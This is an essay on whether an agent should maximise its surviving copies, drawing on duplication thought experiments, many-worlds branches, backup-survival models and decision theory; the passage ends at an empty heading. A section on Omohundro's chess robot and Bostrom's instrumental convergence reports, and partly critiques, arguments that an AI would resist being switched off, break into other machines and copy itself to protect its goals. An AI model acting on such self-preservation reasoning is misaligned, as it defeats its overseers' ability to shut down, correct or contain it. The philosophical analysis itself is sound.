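# Is it rational to maximise the number of one's surviving copies, whatever one's goals?

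## What the claim says and what counts as a copy

According to one argument, any agent should want as many surviving copies of itself as possible, because more copies have more influence on the world and so achieve more of whatever the agent wants. Critics answer that some goals, especially goals about one's own future experience, do not depend on the number of copies. The question belongs to decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its goals, and to the philosophy of personal identity. Philosophers discuss it using thought experiments about duplicating machines. It also arises because some theories in cosmology and quantum physics imply that everyone already has a great many counterparts.

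Suppose a machine can duplicate Anna, and she must decide tonight whether ten of her or only one will be alive tomorrow, counting the original. Each will wake in good health with Anna's memories, character and goals, and she gives up nothing extra by choosing ten. Most people would want to know Anna's goals before saying whether she should pick ten, and the dispute is largely over whether the answer depends on them.

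Here, a copy is a being that starts with the same memories, character and goals as the original. The ten will have different experiences from the first morning, but they still count as copies. The definition leaves open whether any of them is Anna, and whether she can expect to wake as a particular one. The answers depend on one's theory of personal identity.

The advice to take the ten can be stronger or weaker. The weakest version is that a spare surviving copy or two makes success more likely for most goals a person might have. This is easy to accept, and it is consistent with Anna wanting three copies and having no use for a fourth.

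A bolder thesis is that one more copy never hurts, other things equal. "Other things equal" sets aside practical problems, such as copies needing food and housing or disagreeing about who keeps the flat. "Never hurts" allows for cases where an extra copy makes no difference. If Anna wants only that a certain comet miss the Earth, and no number of Annas can affect the comet, another copy neither helps nor hurts her.

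The maximising claim is that every agent should make the number of its surviving copies as large as it can, whatever it wants. This is the disputed claim, and it does not follow from the weaker ones. Even if a further copy never hurts, an agent should maximise only if each further copy does some good, and this has to hold for every goal an agent could have. One coherent goal that ten copies serve no better than one copy is enough to refute the claim. A defender can restrict it to "most agents" or "the usual goals", but that is a different and much safer claim.

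A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it is a means to a final goal, as a train ticket is for someone who wants to see her sister. According to the maximising claim, copies have instrumental value for Anna whatever her final goals are, even if she isn't fond of copies. In this respect they are like money, which is useful to people with very different goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom make similar arguments that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself in existence.

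### Where the copies are

With Anna's machine, all ten copies live in one world. They can meet, lend each other money and divide up a job. Ten Annas can search ten valleys for a lost child in the time one Anna needs to search one. They can also get in each other's way. Having ten copies is plainly different from having one here, and anyone could check the number by counting them.

A very large universe might contain copies that no machine made. Turchin (2018) argues in *Forever and Again* that a human brain has around 5 × 10^26 atoms and can therefore be in only finitely many states, so a universe of sufficient size and variety will contain the same state more than once. He quotes one estimate of 10^(10^(10^122)) megaparsecs for the size of our own "bubble" universe. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, describes such a universe as having a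 great many Earth-like planets, some with people who differ from those on Earth only in their location.

These distant Annas fit the definition of a copy, but they have no causal connection with Anna, so they cannot help her, hinder her or learn that she exists. They think as she does, so they will tend to choose as she does, but no copy's choice causes another's. In Mallah's version, each copy's decision, together with outside circumstances, determines only what happens to the later person on that copy's own planet. Anna can therefore add nine copies on her own planet but cannot change the number elsewhere.

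Adding copies locally may matter less if many exist elsewhere anyway. Yudkowsky considers a parallel question about creating new people in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. In what he calls a Big World, declining to create a person here does not mean that the person never exists, and this thought left him less concerned with creating lots of people and more with the welfare of those already alive. Whether Anna should follow him depends on what she wants. Nine more people to work in her town are as useful as ever if she wants the town to flourish, but if she wants only that someone like her should exist somewhere, that goal is already met before the machine is switched on.

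Branches, a stranger case, come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. It holds that when a quantum experiment has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own world. A branch is one of these outcomes, with everything that belongs to it. The physicist Lev Vaidman explains what this means for a person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026). The Lev of 2026 shares memories with exactly one Lev of 2020 but with many Levs in 2030, and he will correspond to all of them.

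We can call each of those later Levs a continuer, meaning a later being who is connected to an earlier one by memory, character and causation, as a person is to their self tomorrow. Anna's duplicates are also her continuers, but her distant twins are not, because nothing that happens to her affects them. So, as Turchin points out, someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken causal chain can count the selves on other branches as ways of surviving, but not the twins on distant planets.

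Copies on different branches of the many-worlds interpretation can't simply be counted, because the number of branches has no precise mathematical definition. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that even advocates of the interpretation concede this. Measure, the weight of a branch or of a set of copies, does have a precise definition. In quantum mechanics, the measure of a branch is its squared amplitude, where amplitude is the number the theory assigns to each branch. The measures of all the branches add up to one, and measure takes the role of probability, although Adlam and Barandes argue that nothing in the many-worlds picture can justify this use.

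Nobody can feel their measure, and Vaidman remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he would feel the same weight and see the same brightness however tiny his measure became. He still recommends caring about one's later worlds in proportion to their measures. A believer in many worlds who does this will behave much like anyone who weighs outcomes by probability.

Branching, unlike duplication, produces more copies without increasing their total measure. For example, Anna runs an experiment with two outcomes, to which quantum mechanics assigns the measures 1/3 and 2/3. Afterwards there is an Anna on each branch, and their measures add up to one, as before. The Anna on the heavier branch then runs another experiment, which splits her branch into two branches of measure 1/3 each. There are now three Annas, but their total measure is still one. Further experiments wouldn't change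 the total, because each split only divides the measure of an existing branch.

Mallah argues that if every new branch brought a whole extra person, measuring the spin of a particle, a routine laboratory procedure with two possible results, would amount to cloning oneself. In terms of creating human life, it would be equivalent to having a baby, and not measuring the particle would be a crime of omission. He takes this as a reason to reject the assumption, and it does seem a strong one.

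So for branches, the maximising claim has to become a claim about measure. Branching can't increase a person's measure, and it reduces it whenever a branch has no later self of hers on it. If Anna died on the branch with measure 1/3, for example, her total would fall to 2/3.

The machine can still raise her total, because duplicates inside a single branch count separately. Mallah's formula multiplies the squared amplitude of each branch by the number of distinct people there who see the outcome in question, then adds up the results. With ten Annas on the branch with squared amplitude 1/3 and one on the branch with 2/3, the total is 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. The split alone would have left her with 1, so the whole gain comes from the machine.

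Turchin's post *If I care about measure, choices have additional burden* opens by applying the influence argument to branches: a survivor with lower measure has less impact on the multiverse. Turchin then raises a difficulty. People constantly make half-random choices, such as whom to date, which country to move to or which job advertisement to click, and each choice spreads a person over perhaps ten quite different later lives. If lower measure is a loss, every such choice should involve a loss, yet no one notices one.

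By Mallah's accounting, the ten lives together have the same measure the person started with, and only the share of each life has gone down. Anna would have something to regret if she cared about only one of those lives, but if she regards all ten as hers, she has lost nothing and the burden in the post's title disappears.

### What an agent can want

The maximising claim is meant to cover anything an agent might want, including world-directed goals, which are about how the world is, whether or not the agent is there to see it. The philosopher David Papineau gives the example of worrying about what will happen to his garden after his death. The worry is not irrational, even though he will never see how the garden turns out. O'Brien (2025) discusses this example in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, as part of a survey of the dispute over branches.

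Other goals are experience-directed, meaning that they concern what the agent itself will experience. For example, someone who buys a concert ticket to hear the music does not achieve her goal if she sleeps through the concert, however good it is.

A goal is indexical when it refers to its holder, as "that I be rich" does. Copies that share an indexical goal want different things. If each of ten copies of Anna wants to be rich herself and only one inherits a fortune, the other nine don't get what they want. But if all ten just want the garden watered, any one of them can satisfy them all by watering it.

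O'Brien reports a case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin that raises the same problem for quantum branches. A student wants to study both physics and history full-time, and lets a quantum coin decide, so that she studies physics on one branch and history on the other. She wanted to study both subjects herself, and neither of the two later students does. The plan would have worked if her goal had been for each subject to have a student.

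An experience-directed goal is always indexical, since it concerns the agent's own experience, but an indexical goal need not be experience-directed. For example, a man who wants people to remember him after his death has an indexical goal that no experience of his will satisfy. It helps to ask of any goal whether the agent must be there to enjoy the result and whether the goal refers to its holder.

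The "quantum suicide" thought experiment recurs in this literature because it separates a person's future experience from her measure. In it, a person continues to exist only on branches with a chosen outcome, so every later self finds that the outcome occurred, but her total measure is smaller than it was. Both defenders and critics of the reasoning reject it as a guide to action. Turchin, who takes the idea of quantum immortality seriously, begins with a disclaimer that it is "not an argument for suicide" and directs readers who are considering suicide to professional help. Mallah wrote his paper to debunk the reasoning.

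The case means different things for agents with different goals. Turchin imagines a mother who needs 1,000 dollars to pay for her child's cure. Suppose she survives only in the branches where she gets the money, which make up a tenth of the total measure. In all the other branches the child has neither the cure nor a mother, "and this is not what she wants". Turchin calls values like hers world-caring. He contrasts her with a person who cares only about what he might feel, and could therefore ignore the worlds in which he feels nothing.

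O'Brien traces much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in asking what one should expect. The question can mean "what will happen?", in which case every branch is relevant, including those without the person asking. It can also mean "in which future will I find myself?", in which case only branches that contain a later self are relevant. The mother has to ask what will happen. Only someone who cares about nothing beyond his own experience could even try to manage with the other question. Such people are probably rare, since most evolved values are, in Turchin's view, world-caring.

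## The case for: more copies have more influence

Most of what people want doesn't happen by itself. Somebody has to plant the garden or earn the money, and the dead can do neither. The maximising claim starts from this ordinary thought and adds that a copy of Anna would do for her goals whatever Anna would have done. In steps, the argument is:

1. An agent achieves its goals by acting.
2. Only an agent that survives can go on acting.
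3. A copy has the same goal as the original, so when a copy achieves its goal it achieves the original's too.
4. So the more copies survive, the likelier they are to achieve the goal, or the more of it they achieve.
5. So an agent should want as many surviving copies as possible, whatever its goal.

None of these steps is about personal identity. Anna could accept all five while believing that she will die tonight and that ten strangers with her memories will wake tomorrow, as long as the strangers look after her garden. Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems to let her decide about the machine without first settling which of the ten, if any, will be her.

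The first two steps are slightly too strong. Some goals are met without anyone's help, such as Anna's wish that the comet miss the Earth, and a man can affect the world after his death by leaving money to pay a gardener. But the argument requires only that someone who is still around can usually do more than someone who isn't, which is hard to deny.

Step 3 is harder to defend for indexical goals such as being rich, because each of the ten copies wants the money for herself. So the argument works best for world-directed goals. Extending it to indexical goals requires explaining why Anna should care that another woman with her memories gets the money.

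Step 4 doesn't quite follow, because the earlier steps establish that more survivors means more agents able to act, but not that more agents get more done. The phrase "likelier, or more of it" also joins two different ideas. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Suppose Anna wants to plant trees. If promoting her goal means raising the chance that she plants at least one, a tenth copy is almost useless, because one healthy Anna with a spade is practically certain to plant one. But if it means increasing the number of trees, the tenth copy may do as much good as the first.

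### The chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) makes a version of the argument about artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives*. He describes a robot that cares only about playing chess. Without special precautions, he claims, it will resist being turned off, and it will try to break into other machines and "make copies of itself". Nobody has built it to value its own existence, but it can't play chess if it is turned off.

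Omohundro sometimes states the point too strongly. Omohundro (2007) says in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, given at a conference on the future of AI, that for most agents an outcome in which they die has the lowest possible utility. (Utility is a number for how much an agent favours an outcome.) This can't be right for his own example in the talk, a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins. A program that wins a thousand games before someone erases it has done better than one that never won any. It loses only the games it would have gone on to win, and perhaps it loses nothing if a copy wins those games instead.

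Whether copies help a robot depends on what it wants. A robot that wants good chess games to be won, by any machine, gains from every game its copies win, but one that wants to win games itself gains nothing from their wins. It might still keep copies as servants. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) writes that copied systems might together create more utility than a single system, "depending on the precise formulation of their goals".

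In that essay he treats copying mainly as a form of protection, but he says a system could also create "proxy agents", which promote its goals without being copies. This is a problem for the maximising claim. If Anna wants ten valleys searched, nine volunteers are as useful to her as nine duplicates. Her influence depends on how many capable agents are working for her goal, and copying herself is only one way to add them.

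A defender can reply that copies are more trustworthy than volunteers. Omohundro makes a similar point when he says that a system with many copies would usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. However, this reasoning treats a copy as someone else. A copy may be a better ally than a volunteer, but the original has some reason to prefer its own survival to the copy's, which would be strange if only the number of survivors mattered.

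### Bostrom's qualification

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the more careful statement. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of them. An agent with a goal that extends into the future will often be able to advance that goal if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no final value on its own existence.

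Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives". In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom objects that the word suggests an inner urge, which the agent may or may not be able to resist. He observes that people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although nearly everyone has reasons to do it. Similarly, Anna might take the ten copies because she has reasons to, without feeling any urge to copy herself.

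Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, whereas the maximising claim covers all of them. He also notes that humans usually value survival for its own sake, but software agents "can easily switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves". For such agents, he says, preserving a particular implementation or physical object need not be an important instrumental value, and preserving their goals is more fundamental. In a population of agents that swap memories and skills, he suggests, it might make more sense to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or personalities.

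Suppose the chess robot runs on two machines and someone is about to switch one of them off. If either machine alone would play as many good games as both together, the robot has no reason to object. It does have a reason if two machines would win more games than one, or if the second is a backup in case the first breaks down. Bostrom's qualification therefore removes one objection to copying, because an agent need not worry that a copy isn't really itself. It also removes any general presumption in favour of having many copies, since one durable and capable agent might serve a goal better than a million feeble ones.

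A defender of the maximising claim still has to explain how additional copies help. They might replace copies that die, or work at the same time as other copies. On the many-worlds view, they might also be present on branches that no other copy can reach.

### Insurance

If Anna died in a house fire tonight, nine copies of her, each in a different town, could still pursue her goals. Omohundro makes the same argument for machines in his 2013 essay. He notes that damage is typically confined to one place, so a system that aims to protect itself will spread out its copies to make the loss of any one less catastrophic.

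*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) describes a model in which time passes in equal periods and every copy has the same probability μ of perishing in each period, independently of the others. Survivors soon replace any copy that perishes, so the line of copies ends only if all of them perish in the same period. With N copies, the probability of this in any given period is μ^N.

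If μ = 0.1, each copy has a one in ten chance of perishing in any period. To last 1,000 periods, a group of N copies has to avoid losing every copy 1,000 times in a row, which has probability (1 − 0.1^N)^1000.

| Number of copies | Chance that all perish in one period | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically zero (about 10^−46) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
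| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The second copy hardly helps, but the third and fourth help a great deal. The fifth adds about nine percentage points, the sixth about one, and a seventh would add less than 0.1. So insurance has diminishing returns, although over a long period they begin to diminish only after the first few copies.

The ability to replace lost copies quickly protects the goal much more than a large stock of copies at the start. Six copies that nobody replaces would have almost no chance of lasting, since at least one would have to survive all 1,000 periods, and the table's first row gives the odds for each. With replacement, about 600 copies perish over the 1,000 periods and about 600 new ones replace them, though there are never more than six at a time.

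Sandberg and Armstrong are interested in lasting for ever, and for that no fixed number is enough. With six copies the chance of total loss in any period is only one in a million, but over a million periods the chance of survival falls to 37%, and over ten million it is about 1 in 22,000. A larger fixed number only postpones this. The chance of lasting for ever is the infinite product

(1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

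where N(t) is the number of copies in period t. If N stops growing, every later factor is the same number slightly below one, and multiplying by such a number again and again brings the product as close to zero as you like.

The product can stay above zero if N keeps growing, because the risk of total loss then shrinks each period. It stays above zero only if these risks add up to a finite sum. One extra copy per period is more than enough, and Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logarithmic growth can be enough too. Logarithmic growth is very slow, with the number of copies rising by a fixed amount each time the elapsed time is multiplied by ten.

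For example, keep μ at 0.1, start with one copy, and add two more for every tenfold increase in time. That makes three copies by period 10, five by period 100, seven by period 1,000 and only nineteen by period one billion. In symbols, N(t) = 1 + 2 log₁₀(t), rounded up to a whole number. The chance of total loss in period t is then at most 0.1/t², and the risks for all the periods there will ever be add up to no more than

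0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.16.

The chance that total loss ever happens can't exceed the sum of the chances for each period, so the line has at least an 83% chance of lasting for ever.

However, the number of copies must grow fast enough for them to have a chance of lasting for ever. If Anna's copies gained only one member for every tenfold increase in time, the risk in period t would be roughly 0.1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the chance of lasting for ever would be zero. Sandberg and Armstrong show more generally that N(t) = log_a(t) is enough when the base a lies between 1 and 1/μ, provided there is at least one copy to begin with. For such a base, μ^(N(t)) equals t raised to the power log_a(μ), which is below −1, so the sum of the risks is finite.

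All this assumes that the copies' fates are independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard condition to meet in practice. In their simple example of what happens when it fails, a fraction r of M copies always live or die together, while the rest are independent. The first group then counts as a single copy, so the chance of total loss is μ^(1 + (1 − r)M). If five of ten Annas share a house, the other five live apart, and the only threats are local ones such as fire, the chance of losing all ten is the same as for six who live apart.

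Some dangers threaten every copy at once. Sandberg and Armstrong call these common-mode risks and expect them to matter more in practice than separate accidents. If each period carries a one in a thousand chance of something that would kill every Anna, her chance of lasting 1,000 periods can't rise above 37%, however many copies there are. Six copies already bring her within a tenth of a percentage point of that limit. A large population might even add to the danger, since Sandberg and Armstrong mention that big collections of backups could become tempting targets for terrorists.

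They conclude that a drastic reduction in long-term risk doesn't necessarily require enormous resources. This is encouraging for someone who wants her projects to outlast her, but it gives little support to the maximising claim, because six well-separated copies and a reliable way of replacing them already provide nearly all the protection available.

A determined maximiser will answer that "nearly all" is not all, since in the simple model the seventh copy still adds something, and so does the seven-hundredth. Bostrom discusses a similar case in another note to *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might build them and then keep acquiring resources to count them repeatedly. Each further check brings much less benefit than the last, but the agent will continue as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. Extra copies of the agent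 could do some of the counting. The maximiser's conclusion therefore holds for agents that give up nothing by making copies, but it depends heavily on "other things equal", because almost any sacrifice would outweigh the benefit of the seven-hundredth copy.

A backup also doesn't have to be awake. A complete record of Anna in a vault protects her goals against fire just as well as a living duplicate, if someone can turn the record into a person when needed. In his Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro describes systems that copy their utility functions and lock the copies away in safe places, and a utility function can't do anything by itself. The insurance argument therefore gives Anna a reason to be replaceable, but little reason to have ten living copies tomorrow.

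### Parallel work

The second way in which copies might help is that several agents can do more than one. This requires the copies to be active, since a copy in storage can't search a valley, for example. Insurance matters only if something goes wrong, but active copies can get more done even if none of them is ever lost.

How much an extra copy helps depends on the goal. Suppose a child is lost in one of ten valleys, each equally likely, and can survive for three days. One Anna can search one valley a day, so each of the first three Annas adds 30 percentage points to the chance of finding the child in time. A fourth adds the last 10, because four Annas can cover every valley. A fifth adds nothing to that chance, though she may help to bring the child home sooner.

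Making as many copies as possible sounds most sensible in the case of the chess robot. Omohundro's 2013 version of the robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players, and no number of wins is enough. If one robot wins ten games a day, a hundred robots can win a thousand, and the hundredth adds as many wins as the second. But the robots need a thousand willing, good opponents every day, and once these run short, new copies will only take games from the old ones.

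Because copies can work in parallel, having many of them helps with goals that have no natural limit and can be shared among many copies. Some human goals are like this, such as reducing illness in the world. Many others, such as finishing a particular novel or seeing a daughter safely through school, take a lot of work from one person but soon leave little for a second to do.

The returns from extra copies can also rise before they fall. Two Annas can carry a piano that one cannot move, and ten can crew a ship that three could not. In such cases the first few copies achieve more together than they would separately. This supports the modest claim that several copies are better than one, but the gains are limited because a ship needs only so many crew.

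### Coverage of branches

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, survivors might matter in a third way. An agent can act only on the branches where it exists, so someone who cares about what happens on every branch has a reason to exist on as many as possible. Since branches can't be counted, this means existing on branches with as large a total measure as possible.

In Turchin's example, a mother survives only in the worlds where she gets the money for her child's cure. In nine worlds out of ten, the child is left with neither cure nor mother. Suppose the money would come from a quantum lottery ticket. If she held the ticket and stayed alive in every world, the world where she wins would be the same, and in the other nine the child would still be ill but would have a mother who could borrow the money or look for another treatment.

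Making her survival depend on the ticket doesn't produce any extra cures. It only guarantees that she finds the money in every branch where she wakes up, and finding the money was not her goal. She is missing from 90% of the branches, so her loss is 90% of the difference in value between a sick child with a mother and a sick child without one. If she were missing from 45% of the branches, the loss would be half as great.

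Coverage of branches is quite unlike insurance in this respect, because copies on different branches can't replace one another. When one of six Annas in the same world dies, the other five can replace her and almost nothing is lost. But when the mother dies on one branch, the survivor on the winning branch can't take her place there or even send money. The value of being present is therefore linear in measure, meaning that each hundredth of the total is worth as much as any other hundredth if the needs are the same.

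One formula combines the two effects. Let w be the measure of a branch, n the number of copies on it, and f(n) the good that n copies can do there. For someone who weighs branches by their measure, the total good is the sum of w × f(n) over all branches. A branch's contribution is proportional to w, but each extra copy usually adds less when the branch already has plenty.

For instance, suppose there are two branches of equal measure, and Anna's goal on each requires at least one copy of her to survive the year. Each copy has an independent one in ten chance of dying. If both copies are on the same branch, the goal succeeds there with probability 0.99 and fails on the other branch, so the total is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. If there is one copy on each branch, the total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. The second arrangement is nearly twice as good for her goal, but an agent who wanted only to maximise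 the number of copies would be indifferent, because both arrangements have two.

This linear rule holds only for people who care about how much of the world goes well. Turchin also describes values that require just one world with a certain property, however small its measure. A composer might be content if her symphony is performed on at least one branch. After that, she would gain nothing from performances on other branches, so the argument from branches stops applying to her almost immediately.

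The mother, and most people with world-directed goals, can reach the same answer more simply. Turchin considers a man, Bob, with a one in ten chance of winning 1,000 dollars in an ordinary lottery. The expected value is 100 dollars whether there is one world or many, because with many worlds one Bob in ten gets the prize. Turchin reports V. Kosoy's suggestion that quantum immortality shouldn't change anyone's choices if they calculate their expected utilities correctly, and for world-directed goals this seems right. A mother who has never heard of quantum mechanics would treat the nine bad worlds as a 90% risk of dying and leaving her child alone, and she would refuse for that reason. Coverage of branches gives her no new reason to stay alive. It also gives Anna no reason to switch on the duplicating machine, which adds copies to branches where she is already present.

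## The case against: only future experience counts

The mother refuses because she cares about worlds that don't contain her. Now suppose that Anna cares only about what she herself will experience. She wants a good breakfast, a day without pain and some music in the evening. Whether there are ten of her tomorrow or only one, each will eat the same breakfast, and Anna has the same day to look forward to.

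An agent who cares only about her future experience is the main counterexample to the maximising claim. She wants a later self who is well off, and one such self is as good for her as many. Defenders of this outlook often add that she can ignore any world in which she experiences nothing, because it contains nothing for her to enjoy or suffer. This claim is far more contentious than her indifference to extra copies.

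The American philosopher David Lewis accepted both ideas. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* quotes a 2001 letter in which he says that someone about to split into a living and a dead branch should be confident of surviving. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote. "Who needs two?" He had thought so since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but actually duplicated its customers at their destination and killed the originals. Lewis didn't find this very wicked, provided it was painless, and preferred it to a 17-hour flight to Melbourne. He would anticipate the experiences of the copy who arrived, since the other branch would have none.

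The maximising claim implies that the company seriously wrongs its customers by leaving one of each when it could have left two, whereas Lewis's standard implies that they get everything they paid for.

### Bob's lottery

Turchin's distinction between world-caring values and values that a single world can satisfy makes a large difference to what a gamble is worth. Bob's ordinary lottery ticket, with its one in ten chance of 1,000 dollars, was worth 100 dollars with or without many worlds. Turchin then changes the game. Bob takes a sleeping pill before the draw, and he wakes up only in the worlds where his ticket has won. (Turchin tells readers not to try it, since the likely result is injury or death.)

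If Bob averages over all the worlds and scores his own absence as zero, the game is still worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100. If he averages only over worlds in which a Bob wakes up, it is worth 1,000, because every one of those Bobs is 1,000 dollars richer. The rule behind the larger figure is:

value = (sum of m × u over worlds with a survivor) ÷ (sum of m over the same worlds)

Here m is the measure of a world and u is how good the survivor's experience is. Because of the division, the survivors' total measure makes no difference, so a one in a million chance of waking up 1,000 dollars richer is worth as much as being certain to.

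The same rule applies to Anna's machine if each copy counts equally. Ten copies who each have a day worth 8 average 80/10 = 8, the same as a single copy with such a day. But if the tenth copy will have a toothache that makes her day worth only 3, the average falls to 75/10 = 7.5. Anna would then rather not make her, although the tenth Anna harms nobody and has a life worth living. Someone who averages this way must therefore reject even the modest thesis that one more copy never makes things worse.

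Turchin treats wanting one world of a certain kind and caring only about one's own feelings as the same kind of value, but they seem to be different goals. If Bob only wants a rich Bob to exist somewhere, the ordinary lottery already provides one, and he gains nothing from the absence of the others. The figure of 1,000 depends on averaging. The altered game raises the average by removing nine poor Bobs, but no Bob ends up richer than he would have been anyway. Turchin adds that if everyone played, the world would soon be empty and the money worthless, which would spoil the prize even for a selfish winner.

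David Papineau objects to the division itself. He is responding to another philosopher, Peter Lewis, who imagines someone invited to join Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour. There is a 50% chance that an atom will decay, in which case poison kills whoever is inside. Peter Lewis argues that on the "many minds" interpretation, a close relative of many worlds, the person should treat survival as certain, because their only later self will be one who emerges unharmed. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, calls this "premature renormalization". The survivor will be right to be certain of having survived, but the person outside the box isn't on the survivor's branch yet, so for them the probability is still 50%. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain of having won, but that doesn't mean he was certain to win when he bought the ticket.

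O'Brien replies that Papineau assumes what he needs to prove. If every outcome occurs, there are only branches of different measure, with no objective chance of one outcome happening instead of another. The dispute is about how a person should use those measures when deciding. This reply seems fair, but it applies to both sides, because it removes one reason for counting the empty branches without giving a reason to leave them out.

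### Causal and evidential decision theory

Turchin suggests that the two answers to Bob's problem correspond to causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory rates it by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. According to Turchin, causal theory evaluates worlds, while evidential theory evaluates experiences and seems to favour the altered lottery, because Bob can only experience having survived.

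This mapping looks mistaken. The evidential value of an act is

V(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | act) × u(outcome)

where P(outcome | act) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. Given that Bob plays, there is a 0.9 probability that there is no Bob tomorrow. That outcome stays in the sum, with whatever utility Bob gives it. If he gives it zero, the game is worth 100, exactly as it is for a causal theorist. To get 1,000 he would have to use P(outcome | act *and Bob survives*), which adds a condition that isn't part of evidential theory. It is true that Bob will never receive the news of his own absence, but he can assign it a probability in advance, as anyone does who makes a will.

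Causal and evidential theory give different advice when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Anna's choice is evidence of this kind about her distant twins, but Bob's lottery doesn't involve such evidence. The mother and Bob disagree about the lottery because they want different things, whichever theory each accepts. She could refuse to play even if she were an evidential theorist, and a causal theorist in Bob's place could still care only about what he will feel.

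### What averaging over survivors costs

Expected utility theory rests partly on an axiom called independence. If you prefer option A to option B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you A with some probability and otherwise C to one that gives you B with the same probability and otherwise C. The idea is that C is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

Averaging over survivors breaks this axiom. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility, and give Anna two options:

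- A: an even chance of 1,000 dollars or non-existence.
- B: a sure 800 dollars.

If she counts only worlds where she exists, A is worth 1,000 and B is worth 800, so she prefers A. We then mix each option half and half with a sure payoff of 0, where she is alive and gets no money.

| Option | Anna gets the money | Anna gets 0 | No Anna | Average over survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 (1,000 dollars) | none | 1/2 | 1,000 |
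| B | all (800 dollars) | none | none | 800 |
| A mixed with 0 | 1/4 (1,000 dollars) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 250 ÷ 3/4 ≈ 333 |
| B mixed with 0 | 1/2 (800 dollars) | 1/2 | none | 400 |

Her preference has reversed. When A is considered on its own, non-existence doesn't count against it, because there are no poorer survivors to lower the average. In the mixture, the Annas with no money make up two thirds of the survivors under A but only half under B. She prefers A if the chance of reaching it is above three quarters and B if it is lower, so the reversal doesn't depend on the chance being exactly half.

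The reversal makes it hard for Anna to keep to a plan. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss tonight determines whether she gets to choose between A and B tomorrow. On tails she gets nothing. Tonight she averages over both branches and plans to take B, since 400 is more than 333. If the coin lands heads, the Anna who chooses no longer counts the tails branch, because none of her later selves are on it. She compares 1,000 with 800 again and takes A, though she has learned nothing she hadn't allowed for when she made the plan.

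A salesman could exploit this. Before the toss, Anna would pay 50 dollars on both branches to commit herself to B, since an average of 350 is still better than 333. After heads she would pay another 100 to be released, because 850 under A is better for her than 750 under B. She would then face the same gamble as if she had never met the salesman, but with 150 dollars less. If she foresaw this, she would refuse to buy a commitment she could later undo, but she would still have a reason to pay for a binding one. Someone who maximises expected utility never needs to protect herself in this way from a choice she can foresee.

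A defender of averaging can reply that Anna hasn't changed her mind about anything. Tonight she is choosing for two later women, and after the toss the woman on the heads branch is choosing for herself. The two choices differ because her goal is indexical. O'Brien reports a related point from the physicist Sean Carroll, that one future self's gains don't compensate another for her losses. The reply explains the reversal well without attributing any false belief to Anna. But a defender who gives it also concedes that, in practice, she can't rely on her later selves to carry out her plans.

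Some decision theorists reject independence for other reasons. The economist Chew Soo Hong published a weighted utility theory in 1983 in which every outcome has a weight as well as a utility:

value = (sum of p × w × u) ÷ (sum of p × w)

A large weight w makes an outcome count for more than its probability p alone would. Chew wanted to allow choices that many sensible people make but independence rules out. His theory keeps a weaker condition, that a mixture of two options never ranks above both or below both. Averaging over survivors also meets this condition. For example, an even mixture of A and B averages 867, which lies between 800 and 1,000.

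Chew's formula becomes survivor averaging if every outcome with a survivor has a weight of 1 and non-existence has a weight of 0, but Chew's own weights are all positive. With a weight of zero, certain death has a value of 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and a one in a million chance of waking up with 1,001 dollars is worth more than a certain 1,000. If non-existence instead has a weight of one thousandth and a utility of zero, Bob's game is worth about 991 dollars, almost as much as before, but the same prize at one in a million is worth only about one dollar. Someone could therefore discount the empty worlds heavily without ignoring them, although her plans would still be unstable.

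Turchin argues that the rival approach, which multiplies the value of future states by their measure, also has absurd results. Suppose two women in a very large universe have the same memories, except that one had a green first cup and the other a yellow one. If both forget the cup, their minds become identical, and if identity depends only on information, each now has twice the measure. Forgetting one bit doubles a person's measure, so by Turchin's figures forgetting a kilobit multiplies it by about 10^300. Someone who wanted as much measure as possible could therefore pursue it by hitting his head with a stone to lose memories.

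This is awkward for anyone who counts every matching mind in the universe as herself. It is less of a problem for the claim that copies are useful, because forgetting doesn't create anybody. There are still two women afterwards, and their combined influence is no greater than before. It might even be smaller, since both have lost a memory.

### Damaged survivors

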